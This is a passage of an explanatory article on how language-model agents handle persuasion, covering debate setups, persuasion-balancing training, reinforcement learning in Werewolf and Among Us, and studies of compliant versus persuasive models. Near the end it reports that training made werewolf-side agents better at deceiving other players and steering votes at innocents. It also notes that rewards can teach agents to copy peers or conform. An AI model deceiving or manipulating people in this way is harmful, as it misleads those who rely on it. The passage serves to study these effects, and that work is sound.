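Changing the structure of the debate had a larger effect than changing the personas. When a third agent judged between two Qwen debaters, accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 83.62 to 86.65 per cent, and it hardly mattered how agreeable the researchers told the judge to be. Werewolf has no neutral judge, because every player belongs to one of the teams.

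### When the dissenter may be a werewolf

All the debaters in these experiments were trying to find the right answer. In a hidden-role game, an objection can come from an enemy, so it may have no value as evidence.

Suppose a seven-player game has two werewolves. A player who is certainly on the village side, but could be mistaken, accuses Player 2, and Player 6 objects. Villagers object to 30 per cent of false accusations and 10 per cent of true ones. Werewolves defend an accused partner 60 per cent of the time and an accused villager 10 per cent of the time. Another villager, who knows only their own role, is listening.

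- If Player 2 is a werewolf, Player 6 is the partner with probability 1/4. The chance of an objection is 1/4 × 0.6 + 3/4 × 0.1 = 22.5 per cent.
- If Player 2 is innocent, Player 6 is a werewolf with probability 1/2. The chance of an objection is 1/2 × 0.1 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 20 per cent.

The objection is very slightly more likely if Player 2 is guilty. If only villagers objected, an objection would be twice as likely if Player 2 was innocent as if Player 2 was guilty (15 against 7.5 per cent). The rates are invented, but they show why a village can't assume that someone who breaks the consensus is helping it.

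Telling one village agent to play the troublemaker would make this worse. It would object because of its instructions rather than anything it had noticed, and the others might exile it for objecting.

An objection is more useful when others can check its content. A peer who gives the right answer can protect a model from a wrong majority, but the devil's advocate, who gave a second wrong answer, lowered resistance on exam questions in 14 of the 23 models that Hussain and Nielbo tested. In Werewolf, a player who points out that the accuser's story contradicts yesterday's vote, rather than just proposing another suspect, gives the others something to verify, whichever team that player is on.

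### Training for both kinds of persuasion

Retraining the model might achieve what instructions could not. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to reject bad arguments and accept good ones.

1. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer a trivia question separately, so that they have a chance to disagree.
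2. They take turns persuading and responding. At each turn, the software collects several alternative replies, for example one that appeals to logic and one that appeals to emotion, or one that accepts the other's view and one that resists it. The conversation branches into a tree of up to four turns.
3. Each reply gets a point if its answer is right, plus all the points of the replies that follow from it.
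4. The software compares alternative replies to the same message and marks the one with the higher score as better, provided that their answers really differ.
5. Examples of justified resistance are more common than examples of justified acceptance, so the researchers discard some to even out the numbers.
6. They fine-tune a model on the better replies and then train it to prefer them to the worse ones.

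Suppose a model is asked when Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley. The correct answer is 1931, but another model has just argued for 1998. A reply that sticks to 1931 gets one point, and if two correct replies follow from it, its total is three. A reply that accepts 1998 gets no points, and if one correct reply follows from it, its total is one. The model learns to prefer the reply that sticks to 1931. If 1998 had been correct, the same scoring would have favoured accepting it.

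The researchers tested the result on new trivia conversations. In half of them, the model had to keep a right answer, and in the other half it had to accept a correction. The table shows its success rate in per cent.

| Training | Llama 8B, keep | Llama 8B, accept | Llama 70B, keep | Llama 70B, accept | Mistral 7B, keep | Mistral 7B, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 | 25.3 | 65.6 |
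| Acceptance only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 | 20.9 | 62.6 |
| Resistance only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 | 64.7 | 22.4 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 |

Training only for resistance made the models much worse at accepting corrections, and in some runs the 70B model stopped answering questions. Balanced training improved both resistance and acceptance in the Llama models, although acceptance barely rose in the 8B model. Mistral gained 28 points of resistance and lost 6 of acceptance, a far better trade-off than any of the prompts achieved on exam or science questions.

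Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also measured how often a 70B model adopted misinformation when an opponent argued for it over several rounds. The rate was 60.8 per cent before training, 22.7 per cent after balanced training and 15.1 per cent after training only for resistance. A test with only false claims would therefore have favoured resistance-only training, which destroyed the model's ability to learn from others.

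It's less clear that the method would work in Werewolf. The researchers found that the probabilities the trained 8B model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted almost perfectly when it would change its answer. This works for trivia because the model was trained on text about Bentley, but in a new game its estimate of what is plausible would have to come from the game's history. Conversations from Werewolf could replace the trivia in the training data, since the software records the true roles and could score each reply the same way.

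### Rewards that teach copying

Several later studies used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. Song and colleagues gave models quiz questions along with other agents' answers and their record in earlier rounds. Rewarding models for correct final answers worked better than training them to imitate model answers. Imitation cut resistance by about 16 percentage points and raised receptivity by about 7, while reinforcement learning kept resistance within a point of its original level and still improved receptivity. Even in the best version, the models scored 65.6 per cent alone and 60.7 per cent with the other agents present.

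A reward for correct answers can also teach a model to copy. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models alongside two peers, one always right and one always wrong, then tested them when both peers were wrong. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on maths problems fell from 73.0 to 5.4 per cent when it saw only the peers' answers, and from 86.5 to 48.7 per cent when it also saw their reasoning. The percentages fit a test of 74 problems, which is small, but a drop from 54 correct answers to 4 is too large to be chance.

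The model had apparently learned that one of the two answers it was given must be right, which was always true in its training. A Werewolf agent could learn a similar rule from games in which one of two rival seers is always genuine. That rule would mislead it in a game where the real seer died on the first night and both claimants are lying.

Zhou and colleagues propose splitting the judgement into two stages. The model first sees only the earlier rounds and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. It then receives the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. During training, it earns a reward for naming the more reliable peer. Even without training, the split raised Qwen's accuracy on programming questions from 50.0 to 75.7 per cent when it saw only the peers' answers. In Werewolf, the split would stop a dramatic new accusation from affecting how the agent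 judges the accuser's past. A liar could still get around this by building a good record first.

### Training through play

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents in a hidden-role game, a simplified version of Among Us. One imposter kills the other players, called crewmates, who can see what happens in their own room. After each message in a discussion, the software asks every crewmate whom they would vote for. Training rewards crewmates for predicting the imposter from the discussion so far and for sending messages that make other crewmates more confident of the right answer.

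The listening reward comes close to training against susceptibility, because the imposter also speaks and a listener that believes its lies will misidentify the imposter. The crewmates won about twice as often as they did with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also learned to present evidence more clearly, so the win rate alone can't show how much of the improvement came from rejecting lies.

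Zhang and colleagues studied a wider range of games and found that rewarding only wins was unreliable. In Werewolf, their model's average reward rose to about 0.88 during training and then fell to 0.38. Rewarding correct guesses about roles worked better. Qwen2.5 7B's score for identifying the werewolves after three days of play rose from about 0.34 to 0.75, where 1 means naming all of them and nobody else. Its score after one day of play rose only from 0.42 to 0.53, so the model seems to have become better at combining evidence as it accumulated.

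They then trained all the village-side players together, rewarding them for guessing accurately and for moving the group's votes. In nine-player games, the village's win rate rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent. Against werewolves played by nine other models, the village won 72 to 96 per cent of games.

These villages were much better at winning than at identifying werewolves. Against Qwen3.7-Max, for example, they won 94 per cent of games with a role-guessing score of 0.643. Part of their success probably came from coordination, since the same trained model played every village role and other agents followed its intended votes 58 to 73 per cent of the time. People who rated complete games scored the trained villagers 2.25 out of 5 for reading other players, up from 1.35. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a trained villager would reject a false accusation from another villager,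 but they warn that rewarding agreement alone could train agents to conform.

Persuasion can backfire without good judgement, as one experiment with prompts shows. When Zhang and colleagues told villagers running on Qwen3 4B to plan how to influence others, the villagers' win rate fell from 21 to 12 per cent. It rose to 34 per cent when the researchers also told them to track their beliefs about each role.

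The same kind of training can also make agents better at deceiving others. Zhang and colleagues trained a player on the werewolf's side to direct votes at an innocent target, which raised one model's success rate by 28.7 percentage points. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model learned Werewolf by playing every role against itself, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. Developers who train agents through play therefore need to test villagers against equally well-trained werewolves.

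### Do more compliant models win more often?

If following others has benefits, agents that yield more easily might do better in some games. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*. They gave models a 70-item questionnaire about situations such as negotiating and public speaking, and scored the answers from 0 (compliant) to 100 (persuasive). The models then played eight-player Werewolf in random roles. The more compliant models won 54 to 57 per cent of their games, while the more persuasive ones won 40 to 51 per cent. The compliant models were also better at guessing roles.

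This difference could be due to chance. Each model played 24 games three times, for 72 in total, and the gap between the weakest compliant model and the strongest persuasive one was two games. With 72 games, chance alone can move a win rate by more than ten percentage points in either direction. Any difference in how often the models drew the werewolf role would also have affected their win rates, regardless of personality.

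All the models scored between 86.0 and 94.6 on the questionnaire, so even the "compliant" ones chose mostly persuasive answers. The study covers only about a dozen models, which differ in many ways besides this score. GPT-3.5, for instance, is one of the more persuasive models and also one of the oldest. Better reasoning could explain both more accurate role guesses and more wins. Compliance would be useful to a villager if the model accepted true claims more readily than false ones, but the questionnaire doesn't measure this.

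He and colleagues also report that compliant models make better werewolves, because they blend in. They tested six role assignments, playing 20 games with each. The werewolves won 45 per cent of games in each of two assignments with compliant werewolves, and 10 per cent in each of two with persuasive ones. But the role-guessing scores for each company's models imply that both 10 per cent results came from the same pair of werewolves, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. The two most compliant models, GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5, seem to have been the werewolves in one of the 45 per cent assignments and also in another where the werewolves won only 20 per cent. The skill of the players on each side may have mattered as much as how compliant they were.

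A stronger test would use one model and vary only how readily it yields, for example by comparing the versions that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained to resist persuasion, to accept it, or to balance the two. If the balanced version won more games as a villager and followed fewer false accusations, that would be much better evidence that selective yielding helps.
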